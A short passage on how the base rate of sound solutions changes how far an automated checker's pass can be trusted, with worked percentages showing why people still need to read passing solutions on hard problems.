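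If sound solutions are common, a false alarm usually requires no more than another attempt. Suppose the same checker catches the error in 80% of solutions that contain one wrong step. If half of the solutions are sound, 83% of those that pass are sound too. If only one in twenty is sound, as might happen on very hard problems, the figure drops to about 21%. A person would then still have to read the solutions that pass, however strict the pass mark is.
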